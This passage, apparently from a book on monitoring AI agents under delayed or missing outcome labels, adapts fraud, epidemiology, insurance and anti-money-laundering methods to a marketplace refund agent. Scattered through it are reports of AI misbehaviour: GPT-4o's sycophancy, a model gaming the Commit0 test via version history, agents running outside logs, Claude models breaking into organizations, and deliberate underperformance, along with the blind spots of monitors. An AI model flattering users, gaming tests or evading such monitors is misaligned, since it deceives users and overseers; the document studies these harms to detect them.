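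US law makes a similar distinction. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, treats a payment as unauthorized if another person made it without authority and the consumer got no benefit. If the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's payments generally don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, the test is whether the user of the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Both definitions refer to a person, so applying them to software takes some interpretation. A bank could reasonably argue that a customer who connected a card to a shopping agent had authorized it to buy things.

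A user who finds no suitable category for disputing an agent's mistaken purchase may give up, and the purchase will then be wrongly labeled as good. Or the user may report fraud, and the agent's mistake will be recorded as theft. The dispute also passes between the cardholder's bank, the card network, the seller's bank and the seller, so the company that runs the agent may never hear about it.

An investigator could compare the purchase with a record of the user's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, provides for such a record, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorized an agent to buy. The comparison would settle the case of the plane ticket, but not whether a $60 cake tin is a reasonable supply for a cheesecake. The operator should also give users a direct way to report an unwanted purchase, linked to the order and the session, whether or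 not they are entitled to a refund.

### When a favorable signal is misleading

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and their ratings and usage looked favorable. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

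User ratings fail two of the tests for a good signal, because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to report it and a model can raise its ratings by being agreeable. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training the update. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it whether or not its answers have improved, so the favorable test result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

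The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from wider use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback was among the signals it watched over the weekend, so that feedback had some value. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and a general measure of whether people liked the model was not an adequate substitute.

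GPT-4o was answering questions in a chat, but the marketplace could make the same mistake with its refund agent if it judged the agent by customer satisfaction. A customer who wrongly receives $80 has good reason to give the agent five stars, so the agent would score best by approving every request. The sellers would be much better judges because they lose the money.

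## Estimating misbehavior before the reports are in

Even good outcome signals arrive late, and the delay makes an agent look better than it is. Suppose the marketplace's agent makes the same number of wrong payments every week. Sellers and warehouse staff have had three months to report errors from early spring but only a few days to report last week's, so a chart of reported errors by week of payment will slope down toward the present. A chart drawn next month will show the same slope, and this can happen even while the agent is slowly getting worse.

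Health agencies face this problem in every outbreak, because hospitals and laboratories take days or weeks to report a case. According to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026), most agencies either show the uncorrected counts or cut off the most recent dates. Cutting off recent dates is less misleading, but it removes the weeks in which a new fault in an AI agent would first appear.

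The blind period is the stretch of recent activity for which most labels have not arrived. Its length depends on the signal. In one real card-fraud system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the operator blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one more transaction within a day of the first fraud, so even a short blind period can be expensive.

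### Comparing cohorts at the same age

The remedy is to compare each week's refunds with those of earlier weeks when they were the same age. A cohort is all the actions taken in the same period, followed together as their labels arrive. The marketplace groups refunds by the week the agent paid them, and counts the reports for each cohort after one week, two weeks and so on.

Suppose that sellers have 90 days to contest a refund, so a cohort is complete after 13 weeks. In past cohorts, 20% of the reports arrived within one week, 40% within two, 60% within four and 85% within eight. The estimate for a new cohort is then:

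expected total = reports so far ÷ share normally received by that age

| Age of cohort | Share normally received | Reports so far | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 100% | 31 | 31 |
| 8 weeks | 85% | 25 | 29 |
| 4 weeks | 60% | 19 | 32 |
| 2 weeks | 40% | 12 | 30 |
| 1 week | 20% | 12 | 60 |

The two newest cohorts each have 12 reports, the lowest count in the table. That is normal for a cohort that is two weeks old, but it is twice the usual 6 for one that is one week old. This suggests that the agent made about 60 wrong payments in the most recent week instead of 30.

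Estimates of the share of reports that arrive within a given time must allow for reports that are still on their way. A company that measures delays using only the reports it already has will miss the slowest ones, conclude that people report faster than they do, and so underestimate misbehavior. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment risk, leaves labels that had not yet arrived out of its table of reporting delays. Few should be missing, though, because the payments date from April and May and the labels run to 26 October.

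Insurers have long used a version of this estimate to calculate how much money to set aside for accidents that have happened but nobody has reported yet. They arrange past claims in a table with a row for each accident year and a column for each year since. Recent rows are shorter because their later columns are still in the future, so the filled part forms a triangle, which epidemiologists call a reporting triangle. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) traces the same idea through both fields. Nowcasting means estimating the present from incomplete data.

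The insurers' usual method, the chain ladder, estimates the missing reports one interval at a time. For the refunds, the company adds up the reports that past cohorts had after two weeks and divides by the total for the same cohorts after one week. If the sums are 480 and 240, reports normally double in the second week. The later factors are 1.5 (from two weeks to four), 1.42 (from four to eight) and 1.18 (from eight to thirteen). Multiplying all four gives about 5, so a cohort with 12 reports after one week should end up with about 60. Dividing by 20% gives the same result, but each chain ladder factor can be calculated from every cohort old enough for that step, including those with reports still to come. The estimate therefore reflects a recent change in reporting speed sooner.

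In *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, Mack (1997) warns that the chain ladder method depends on assumptions, though it seems to need almost none. It assumes that expected growth from one age to the next is the same for every cohort, however quickly that cohort has grown so far. Overtime at a warehouse can easily break this assumption. If staff open two weeks' worth of returned boxes in one week, the cohort will have many reports early and few the week after, and the chain ladder will project far too many.

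Johnson and colleagues tested their version of the method on German COVID-19 hospital admissions and English norovirus cases, and it improved on the raw counts in both. For the German data, its 95% ranges contained the final figure 96% of the time.

### Deciding whether a rise is real

Twelve reports is a small number to base a decision on. If wrong payments occur independently of each other, their count follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard error of roughly the square root of the count. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, and dividing by 0.20 gives a standard error of about 17 for the estimate of 60. A rough 95% range is 26 to 94, which just includes the usual 30.

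The company can also calculate how often it would see such a count if nothing had changed. At the old rate it expects 6 reports in the first week, and 12 or more occur by chance about 2% of the time. If it checks weekly and treats 12 or more reports as an alarm, it will get about one false alarm a year. Few companies would mind that, but if errors have doubled, the first week's count will reach 12 only 54% of the time, so the check will often miss the change.

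Waiting another week helps considerably:

| | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Reports expected at the old rate | 6 | 12 |
| Reports expected if errors have doubled | 12 | 24 |
| Estimated total in that case, with standard error | 60 ± 17 | 60 ± 12 |
| Chance of at least that many reports at the old rate | 2% | 0.15% |
| Chance of catching a doubling, with about 2% false alarms | 54% | 82% |

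The last row assumes that the company raises the alarm at 12 reports after one week and at 20 after two. The price of waiting is another week of errors, about 30 wrong payments more than usual, or $2,400 at $80 each. That is cheap enough that the marketplace could start with a quick look at the 12 reported refunds and wait a week before doing anything drastic. For an agent that can delete customers' data, a week might be far too long. (Where to set the alarm also depends on how many alerts the staff can review, which a later chapter covers.)

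These percentages are too optimistic if errors come in groups, like the complaints that stem from one misread clause. If reports always arrived in threes, the average would still be 6 in the first week, but 12 or more would occur by chance 14% of the time, or about once every seven weeks.

To account for extra variation, Johnson and colleagues go back to earlier dates, make the estimate using only the reports available at the time, and compare it with the later count. The marketplace could do this for every week of the past year in an afternoon to learn how wrong its estimates usually are, without assuming that errors are independent.

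### When reports speed up or slow down

The estimate assumes that people report errors as quickly as they used to. Suppose the marketplace adds a button that lets sellers contest a refund with one click, and 40% of reports now arrive in the first week instead of 20%. A normal cohort with 30 wrong payments will produce 12 reports that week, and the company will estimate 60 wrong payments. If instead the warehouse falls behind and only 10% of reports arrive in the first week, a cohort with 60 wrong payments will produce 6 reports and look normal.

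This kind of false alarm fades as the cohort gets older. If errors have doubled, the cohort will have about 36 reports after four weeks, and the estimate will stay at 60. If sellers are only reporting faster, it might have 24 reports by then, which would lower the estimate to 40, and the estimate will keep falling toward 30.

The company can often tell sooner which has happened by looking at its older cohorts. A new button speeds up reports about every recent refund, including those the agent paid a month ago, so reports rise for several cohorts in the same week, whereas a faulty new version of the agent affects only the refunds it decided. Mack gives a test for the equivalent problem in insurance, where a major change in how a company handles claims distorts several accident years at once.

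Large shifts in reporting delays do happen. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, uses official complaint statistics to set its reporting delays. About 35% of victims report quickly, with a median of 20 minutes, and the rest take a median of 120 hours. Under the rules for 2026, the simulator's median delay in opening a complaint drops to 63 seconds. A bank that kept using the old delays would mistake the increase in early complaints for a rise in fraud.

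Small groups may not have enough past reports to measure their own delays, and using a larger group's delays is risky. When Johnson and colleagues applied Germany's national delays to each age group, the error score rose by 14% overall. It more than doubled for children under five, because hospitals reported their cases faster than average, so the method overestimated the total. The marketplace should therefore be careful about applying its clothing department's delays to a new furniture department, where returns take longer to reach the warehouse.

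A new kind of error can also have a different reporting delay. If the agent starts paying some customers twice, the company may find out only when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month. Until then, the first week's count will stay at about 6. More careful arithmetic won't fix this, because the people who report early are not the people who would notice this error. Mack makes the same point about insurance, where the standard error does not account for changes as fundamental as the emergence of asbestos claims.

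### Indicators that need no labels

Companies also look for signs of trouble that don't depend on reports. They watch for changes in the requests the agent receives, in the scores a monitoring model gives each case, and in how often two models disagree. This data is available within hours. Changes in it are signs of drift, which means change over time in the cases or in what makes a case bad.

The population stability index is a common measure of how much inputs have changed. For each category of request, the company subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share. The index is the sum of these products. Financial firms often treat an index above 0.2 as a significant change, but Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that this threshold has little theory behind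 it.

Suppose that requests with a photo of a damaged item rise from 10% to 20% of the total. The index is 0.10 × ln(2) − 0.10 × ln(0.80/0.90), or about 0.08, so this doubling wouldn't trigger the alarm. Rare errors barely change the index. If a particular false story goes from 30 requests in 100,000 to 60, the index rises by about 0.0002.

More sensitive tests can flag changes that don't matter. In a second study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Solozobov cites work on supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, who found that every one of their tests for changed inputs gave a highly significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues report from their experience at Booking.com that changes to a company's own website are likely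 to set off false alarms. Such changes tend to be sudden, while fraudsters usually shift their methods gradually. The marketplace should at least mark the dates of its own releases on the chart.

Disagreement between models is probably the most promising of the three for AI agents, because a company can have a different language model decide the same refund. If it does this for 2,000 refunds a week and the share on which the models disagree rises from 3% to 5%, that is 40 more disagreements, which is well beyond chance and worth investigating. But at the usual base rate, a random 2,000 refunds contain fewer than one wrong payment on average. Nearly all the disagreements will be about borderline cases, so they can't be used to estimate how many payments were wrong.

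### Predicting a model's errors

Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) worked at Mastercard, where labels often arrive one to six months late. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* describes their system, PRODEM, which trains a second model to predict when a fraud model will be wrong.

The test of PRODEM used nine months of card transactions from one large bank, over three million a month, and a similar dataset on whole accounts. An ordinary fraud model was trained on the first two months. A larger neural network then learned from the third month both to imitate the fraud model's scores and to predict its errors. For the remaining six months, PRODEM added up the predicted errors to estimate how many false alarms the fraud model was raising and how much of the stolen money it was catching. It raised an alert if, for example, estimated false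 alarms rose 25% above their starting level.

PRODEM detected the decline in the fourth of the six test months on both datasets. The best alternatives, which used changes in the inputs or the fraud model's uncertainty, detected it in the fifth. About two thirds of the errors that PRODEM predicted were real, and it found about two thirds of all errors.

PRODEM's estimates of false alarms were fairly accurate. On the transaction data, false alarms rose by 201% over the six months, and PRODEM estimated a rise of 170%. It was much less reliable about missed fraud. The share of fraud value that the model caught fell by 56% on the transaction data, where PRODEM estimated 34%, and by 32% on the account data, where it estimated 51%. So PRODEM correctly detected that the model's performance was getting worse, but a bank couldn't have used it to work out its losses.

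One month's advance warning is useful, but PRODEM's second model requires labels for its own training month. If some labels take six months to arrive, those for the third month are complete only in the ninth, after the test was over. A company using PRODEM live would have to train the second model on older or incomplete data, and might lose some of the advantage.

The marketplace would also struggle to collect enough examples. The published fraud rate implies that Mastercard's training month contained roughly 6,300 fraudulent transactions. At 30 wrong payments a week, the marketplace would need four years to collect that many, during which it would replace its agent several times.

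### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

Solozobov tested what label-free indicators can detect, using a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and then monitored it over five more 30-day periods. The indicators were the model's scores, its uncertainty and the distribution of 52 inputs.

In one version of the data, Solozobov added random noise to three of the inputs, and the indicators detected this in all five periods. In another version, he left the inputs alone but relabeled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate. The indicators didn't detect this in any period. Their values were the same as for the original data, even though the share of fraud had fallen to 0.2% by the last period.

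The indicators' successful detections did not always mean that the fraud model was performing worse. In the first period with added noise, they raised an alarm even though the model was working as well as before, with an F1 score of 0.179 compared with 0.178 on the original data. In the last period with changed labels, the F1 score had fallen from 0.142 to 0.008, but the indicators showed nothing unusual.

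The failure to detect changed labels follows from logic, so a better indicator would not have helped. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a study from American Express, set out the reason in one line:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here x is everything the company has recorded about a case, and y is the label. P(x) describes how common each type of case is, and P(y | x) is the chance that a case of that type is bad. Without labels, the company sees only x, so if P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, any indicator it calculates must stay the same, apart from chance. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans, where changing only the outcomes moved none of four indicators in any period.

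For example, suppose the marketplace stops refunding opened cosmetics on 1 May, but nobody updates the agent's instructions. Customers send the same requests as in April, and the agent approves them as before. The inputs and scores don't change, but hundreds of approvals are now wrong.

Disagreement between models is subject to the same limit. Solozobov's first study rates it as moderately able to detect a change in what makes a case bad, but did not test this. If the models and the requests stay the same, the models will disagree as often as before. Disagreement would reveal the cosmetics problem only if one of the models had the new policy. This is a good reason to give a second model the current rules, not just the agent's instructions.

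The limit applies only to what the company has recorded. A thief can often make every field of a card payment look normal, but an agent's transcript also contains the customer's words, the photos and the agent's reasoning, so a real change is more likely to leave a trace. That trace is hard to find among thousands of harmless changes in wording, and customers who stop sending back the goods they promised to return may write the same messages as honest ones.

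Learning some of the outcomes earlier would reduce this limit. *Mind the gap* describes how Meta does this for customer nonpayment, which it otherwise learns about weeks or months later. Meta uses signals from soon after the transaction as temporary labels. These are noisier than the final labels but more recent, and using them increased revenue in a live test. The marketplace could treat a refund as doubtful if the carrier hasn't scanned the parcel within ten days. It would have to keep checking this rule against the final labels, since some honest customers are slow to mail the parcel.

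The company could also ask the warehouse to open boxes from the latest refunds first. If this raised the share of reports arriving in the first week from 20% to 40%, the company would know as much after one week as it now does after two. It would need to update its reporting shares at the same time, or its first-week estimate of misbehavior would be twice as high as it should be. Cases that its own reviewers find should go in a separate count, because they arrive on a different schedule (a later chapter explains how to combine the two).

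### Repeated tasks and new ones

Cohort correction also works well for agents that do the same job many times. How quickly a wrong refund is discovered depends mainly on sellers, carriers and bookkeepers, who don't change when the company installs a new model. So the old version's reporting shares are a reasonable starting point for the new version, unless the new version makes new kinds of mistakes. If the company releases a new version every month, it should start a new cohort with each release. Otherwise a cohort will mix good and bad versions, and three more versions will be in use before it is complete.

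Coding agents are a likely second case. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted fixes over 30 days, which gives the start of a reporting curve but leaves out slower fixes. A software company could build a fuller curve from its own history.

The method is of little use for a task that an agent has never done before, because there are no finished cohorts to show what share of reports normally arrives in the first week. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty at the start of an outbreak. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* recommends choosing the longest plausible delay from knowledge of how the reporting system works. Some delays have a firm limit. Tax and colleagues note, for example, that card issuers set a deadline for disputes. The company can use the deadline to judge when most disputes will be in, but not how many to expect in the first week.

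Misbehavior on rare tasks is hard to estimate even when the delays are familiar. A cohort that will eventually bring 15 reports has about a 5% chance of bringing none in the first week, and dividing zero by the 20% expected by then gives an estimate of zero. An operator with a small, new agent therefore can't rule out several bad outcomes after one week without reports. The break-ins that Anthropic found after three and seven months would have appeared as many such weeks in a row. For tasks like these, the operator has to rely on action-level checks and transcript review until it has enough history to interpret a lack of reports.

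## Monitoring when nobody reports the harm: money laundering

Correcting for late reports works only if the reports eventually arrive. Some harm never leads to a complaint, so a cohort with no reports after 13 weeks may still contain a lot of misbehavior. Banks face this problem when they look for money laundering.

Card fraud has a victim who complains, but everyone involved in a laundering payment wants it to go through. The customer is a launderer or works for one, and the bank earns fees. The victims of the crime that produced the money seldom know which accounts it passed through.

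### From an alert to a police file

In a hypothetical case, 14 people each send $1,200 to a student's account in one week. On Friday, $16,500 of the $16,800 goes to an electronics exporter abroad. The bank's software raises an alert because the account received money from at least ten people in a week and passed on more than 90% of it.

An analyst sees that the student told the bank to expect about $900 a month from a part-time job. The account would look much the same if the student were collecting money for a club trip, but that wouldn't explain paying an electronics exporter. The analyst passes the case to an investigator, who decides to file a suspicious activity report.

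The legal standard for filing is low. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a bank must file a suspicious activity report if at least $5,000 is involved and it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, stresses that a report is not a finding of guilt. Even so, to produce this label, banks in the institute's survey spent an average of 21.41 hours per report, while the government's estimate was 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*.

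The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. Government agencies searched FinCEN's database of bank reports more than 63.9 million times, mostly through their own connected systems.

Eight months later, a detective investigating a drug ring searches for the exporter's name and finds the report. The 14 payers were buying drugs, which is why none of them complained. The detective subpoenas the student's account records, and prosecutors use them in court, probably without citing the report, because such reports are confidential. The bank can guess from the subpoena that its suspicion was useful, but it may never learn how the case ended.

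Most reports probably don't get that far. The Bank Policy Institute found that about 4% of more than 640,000 reports from 2017 led to follow-up from law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further. Both figures are old, and a lack of follow-up doesn't mean nobody used the report. Justice Department officials told GAO they may read more than 100 bank reports for one investigation, and that only some are useful.

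More recently, the US tax agency (IRS, 2026) reported that 11.7% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 began with a bank report, compared with 13% in fiscal 2020 and 2021. It also says that almost 89% of its investigations had a bank report on the main subject. But that figure includes the reports that banks must file on every cash transaction above $10,000, and many owners of cash businesses would have one anyway.

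### What banks hear back

GAO found that US law enforcement agencies largely don't record which reports they used or what came of them. Their case systems don't track evidence in that much detail, and no law defines what it means to "use" a report. Even the two agencies that kept some records didn't track the time between filing and use. So banks lack labels, and they also lack the data on reporting delays that cohort correction needs.

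FinCEN now publishes some totals. In fiscal 2025, for example, courts convicted 2,795 subjects of FBI investigations tied to bank reports. But a bank can't tell from a total which of its own reports were right. Banks get more specific feedback through an annual award for investigators, because FinCEN writes to the institutions whose reports helped in the nominated cases. The latest round had 37 successful prosecutions, in which investigators reviewed 16,172 reports. A bank that relied on these letters would learn that a few of its reports had helped, but not which ones were mistaken.

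Banks interviewed for GAO (2024) asked for more updates on priority threats and tips on improving their reports. In March 2025, the IRS announced CI-FIRST, a program to give banks feedback they can act on.

UK banks get a quick answer to one kind of report, in which they ask the authorities for consent before making a payment they suspect. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* list 57,666 such requests in 2024–25, about 7% of the 866,616 reports the agency received. The average decision took 2.8 days, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), and refusals stopped £382.6 million. But consent is a poor basis for labelling a payment innocent, because the police may let it through for lack of evidence or because they have more urgent cases.

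### What a model learns from filed reports

Many banks would like a model to find suspicious customers, and past reports are the obvious training data. If every report begins with an alert, such a model estimates:

P(report | x) = P(alert | x) × P(report | alert, x)

Here x is again everything recorded about a case. The first factor describes the bank's rules, and the second describes its analysts. Neither is the probability that the customer is laundering money.

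Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are launderers. Its rules raise alerts on 40 of the launderers and 400 honest customers, and the analysts report 30 and 60 of these. The training data then contains 90 positive cases, two thirds of them innocent, and treats 70 launderers as normal. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would appear to have 100% precision and recall. Its true precision would be 33% and its true recall 30%, but the bank couldn't calculate either figure because it doesn't know who the launderers are. (A later chapter covers what happens when such a model then chooses the cases for review.)

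The reports also cover different offenses. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) lists about 1.75 million reports of fraud and 1.63 million of money laundering, out of 4.6 million, and one report can name several offenses. A model trained on all the reports would partly learn to detect fraud. Ten institutions filed about 48% of the reports, so a model trained on national data would also learn those institutions' reporting habits.

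Banks have reasons to report customers they barely suspect. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) argued to Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that penalties for missed reports encourage banks to file too many. The institute's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the incentive is real, since an unnecessary report takes some staff time and a missed one can lead to a fine.

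The standard for reporting also changes. In October 2025, FinCEN clarified that cash activity close to the $10,000 limit doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report. If banks follow this, they might not report behavior in November that they would have reported in September. No indicator based only on the inputs can detect this drift in the labels.

Researchers have nevertheless built useful models from such data. In *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues trained a model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The data included ordinary transactions, alerts that analysts had closed, and cases that the bank had reported to the authorities. The model used the background and past transactions of the sender and receiver to estimate the probability that a new transaction should lead to a report. It performed better than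 the bank's existing approach. Leaving out either the closed alerts or the ordinary transactions could make it worse, presumably because it then learned only part of the difference between everyday activity and a reportable case.

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) added information about the connections between accounts to its model. On data from a real bank, the model removed 80% of the false alarms raised by existing rules and kept more than 90% of the true alerts. The true alerts were cases that human investigators had judged suspicious, so this is good evidence that the model can save investigators time, but it doesn't show that the model can find laundering they would miss. The next chapter covers how to tune such alerts.

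Later work has done little to fill this gap. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), most deployed systems use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. But published studies rarely report how many alerts were worth an analyst's time or how many additional real cases a model found.

### Two discoveries that took years

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian branch in 2007. In 2018 the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which investigated the branch for the bank, reported that about 10,000 customers from outside Estonia had moved roughly €200 billion through it by 2015. The branch had its own computer platform, so the group's transaction monitoring didn't cover it. Russia's central bank had warned about the branch in 2007, and an employee raised the alarm internally in December 2013. By the time of their report, 11 years after the first warning,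 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers and considered the vast majority suspicious, but most had not been found guilty of a crime.

TD Bank also monitored too few of its US transactions. The US Justice Department found that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included all domestic transfers through the main US clearing system and most checks. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024. Investigators had used bank reports in the case, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*.

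A better model would not have helped with transactions it never received. Counting alerts would not have revealed the gap either, because a monitor that covers 8% of the volume can still produce enough alerts to keep its analysts busy. The marketplace can find such a gap without labels by comparing the number of refunds in its payment system with the number that went through monitoring, and investigating any difference. The same comparison would expose agents that run outside the company's logs, like the ones on Anthropic's computing cluster.

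### Methods that need no labels

Peer-group comparison identifies customers who behave differently from similar customers. Suppose the cafés that bank with one branch deposit an average of $18,000 in cash a month, with a standard deviation of $5,000. A café that deposits $41,000 is 4.6 standard deviations above the average. An analyst then has to investigate whether the café is laundering drug money or has a legitimate reason for the extra cash, such as high sales from being next to a stadium.

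The result depends heavily on the choice of peers. Compared with all small businesses, including supermarkets, the café wouldn't stand out. If many of the peers are launderers, they raise the average and hide each other. Comparing Danske's foreign customers in Estonia only with one another would have made many of them look normal.

Totals reveal activity spread over many small payments. For example, suppose six accounts in different names share a phone number, and each receives $3,000 a week. No single account stands out, but together they receive $936,000 a year. The bank has to decide which accounts belong together and over what period to add them up. A longer period catches slower schemes but delays the alert. A later chapter covers customers who split their payments to stay below a limit.

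Network methods treat accounts as points and payments as links between them. The software looks for patterns such as money that flows from many accounts into one and leaves the same day, or money that returns to its owner through several companies. It can also count the steps between a customer and an account the bank has already reported. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes the Mule-Trace algorithm, which follows whole chains of payments to find mules (people who move criminal money through their accounts).

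A single bank sees only part of such a chain. US law lets registered institutions share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 65,480 (1.4%) of that year's reports mentioned such sharing. The UK is trying to combine data from banks and the authorities. According to the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025/2026*, this work has helped banks strengthen their preventive controls.

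### Comparing groups of AI agents

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applies a kind of peer-group comparison to AI agents. Its tool compares the transcripts of different groups, such as several models doing the same tasks, and shows a reviewer what is unusual about each group. The tool doesn't need labels or a list of misbehaviors to look for.

A language model first summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and leaves out details such as file names. Software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. At each point p, the tool calculates:

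difference(p) = density of this group's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

Points with a large positive difference are red on the map. A person reads a few actions from the red areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool on Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. One red area contained actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 looked up the original code in the project's version history. After the test's maintainers removed this history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. An automated judge might have missed this, since Claude Opus 4.6 classified a similar action from another test as routine until the researchers gave it the description of the original problem.

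The tool also saved a lot of reading. Across three sets of transcripts, reviewers following its suggested order would reach the first confirmed misbehavior after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order.

Misbehavior would be harder to find in the marketplace, where only 0.03% of refunds are known to be wrong. In two of these sets, it made up 1.1% and 2.0% of the actions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very rare misbehavior may not form a visible cluster, and that the method is less effective when every group misbehaves equally often. Its summaries also remove details. A refund for an empty box and a proper refund would probably both be summarized as "approve a refund after checking the return" and end up in the same place on the map. Hodoscope is therefore better suited to finding a new way of working, such as a version of the agent that no longer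 asks for photos.

Turning these discoveries into instructions for an automated judge had mixed results. Six examples of cheating helped two weaker models detect more of it. But recall fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest judge tested, with the false-positive rate held at 5%. The examples may have made it focus too narrowly on the kinds of cheating they described.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrow instead from payment fraud detection in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*. Their system scores the whole session up to the agent's next proposed action, and can block that action. Its 42 inputs include the accumulated risk of the tools used so far, sudden bursts of risky actions, and whether the agent is emailing someone new. One attack it looks for is an agent reading a sensitive file and later emailing someone outside the company.

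In a test on invented sessions, the system had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.66, and took 4.6 milliseconds per check. But half of the test sessions were attacks. If the individual checks were split the same way, the false-positive rate was about 7%. At the marketplace's base rate, the system would then flag about 20 real cases a week and raise about 7,300 false alarms. The researchers also knew which sessions were attacks because they had created them, so the test avoids the main difficulty of laundering. The system is an action-level check with a longer memory, and would miss a pattern spread over many sessions unless someone also totaled the activity across them.

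### Agent harms that resemble laundering

Refunds that the agent wrongly grants resemble card fraud, but wrongly refusing them is more like money laundering, because the harm often goes unreported. If the agent tells customers they aren't entitled to a refund when they are, many will believe it. The company keeps the money, so its accounts still balance and nobody inside has much reason to investigate.

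This is one form of slanted advice, in which each answer sounds reasonable but the answers as a whole favor someone. The marketplace can look for it by comparing versions of the agent. If the old version refuses 12% of 5,000 requests about damaged electronics and the new one refuses 15% of 5,000 similar requests, the difference is more than four standard errors. The new version could still be an improvement if the old one was too generous, so someone has to check a sample of the refusals against the returns policy. Totals can also help detect other kinds of slant. One recommendation of an expensive charger is weak evidence, but if the agent recommends the same seller's chargers in 40% of sessions, the company should find out why.

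Subtle underperformance also goes unreported. An agent that looks for duplicate refunds might find only half of those it could, and nobody will complain about the rest. Unlike a bank monitoring its customers, the company can rerun the task by giving the same records to a different model and comparing the results. If the second model finds many more duplicates, the first one is missing them, whether through inability or lack of effort. If both miss the same ones, the comparison will be falsely reassuring, just as a launderer looks normal when compared with other launderers.

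Harms to outsiders may be the hardest to see. Suppose the marketplace's agent checks competitors' prices by loading 50 pages from a small shop's website in each session. Over 10,000 sessions, the shop pays to serve 500,000 page loads. It may notice only that its site is slow, and the marketplace has no record of the cost. Two of the three organizations that Claude models broke into in 2026 hadn't noticed the break-ins. The marketplace can at least count its agents' contacts with each outside system and look into sudden increases. Its agents should also identify the company whenever they visit another site, so that a shop owner who notices a problem knows where to complain.

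## Setting alert thresholds when few alerts can be reviewed

Peer comparisons, network searches and scoring models all produce lists of suspicious cases for people to examine. The alert budget is the number of alerts that reviewers can examine in a given period. The marketplace can review 200 refunds a week, so it has to decide which ones to review and whether 200 is enough.

### How many false alerts to expect

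Precision depends on recall, the base rate and the false-positive rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 30 of 100,000 refunds are bad, the first chapter's detector (90% recall, 1% false-positive rate) raises 27 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same recall, it can wrongly flag only 27 good refunds, a false-positive rate of about 0.027%.

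| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 1,000 | 2.6% | 342 hours |
| 0.1% | 27 | 100 | 21% | 42 hours |
| 0.027% | 27 | 27 | 50% | 18 hours |

The last column assumes 20 minutes per alert, as *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) does in estimating analysts' workload. That study also assumes six productive hours a day. At that pace, the first detector's alerts would require 11 or 12 full-time reviewers, and the marketplace's 200 reviews would require about two.

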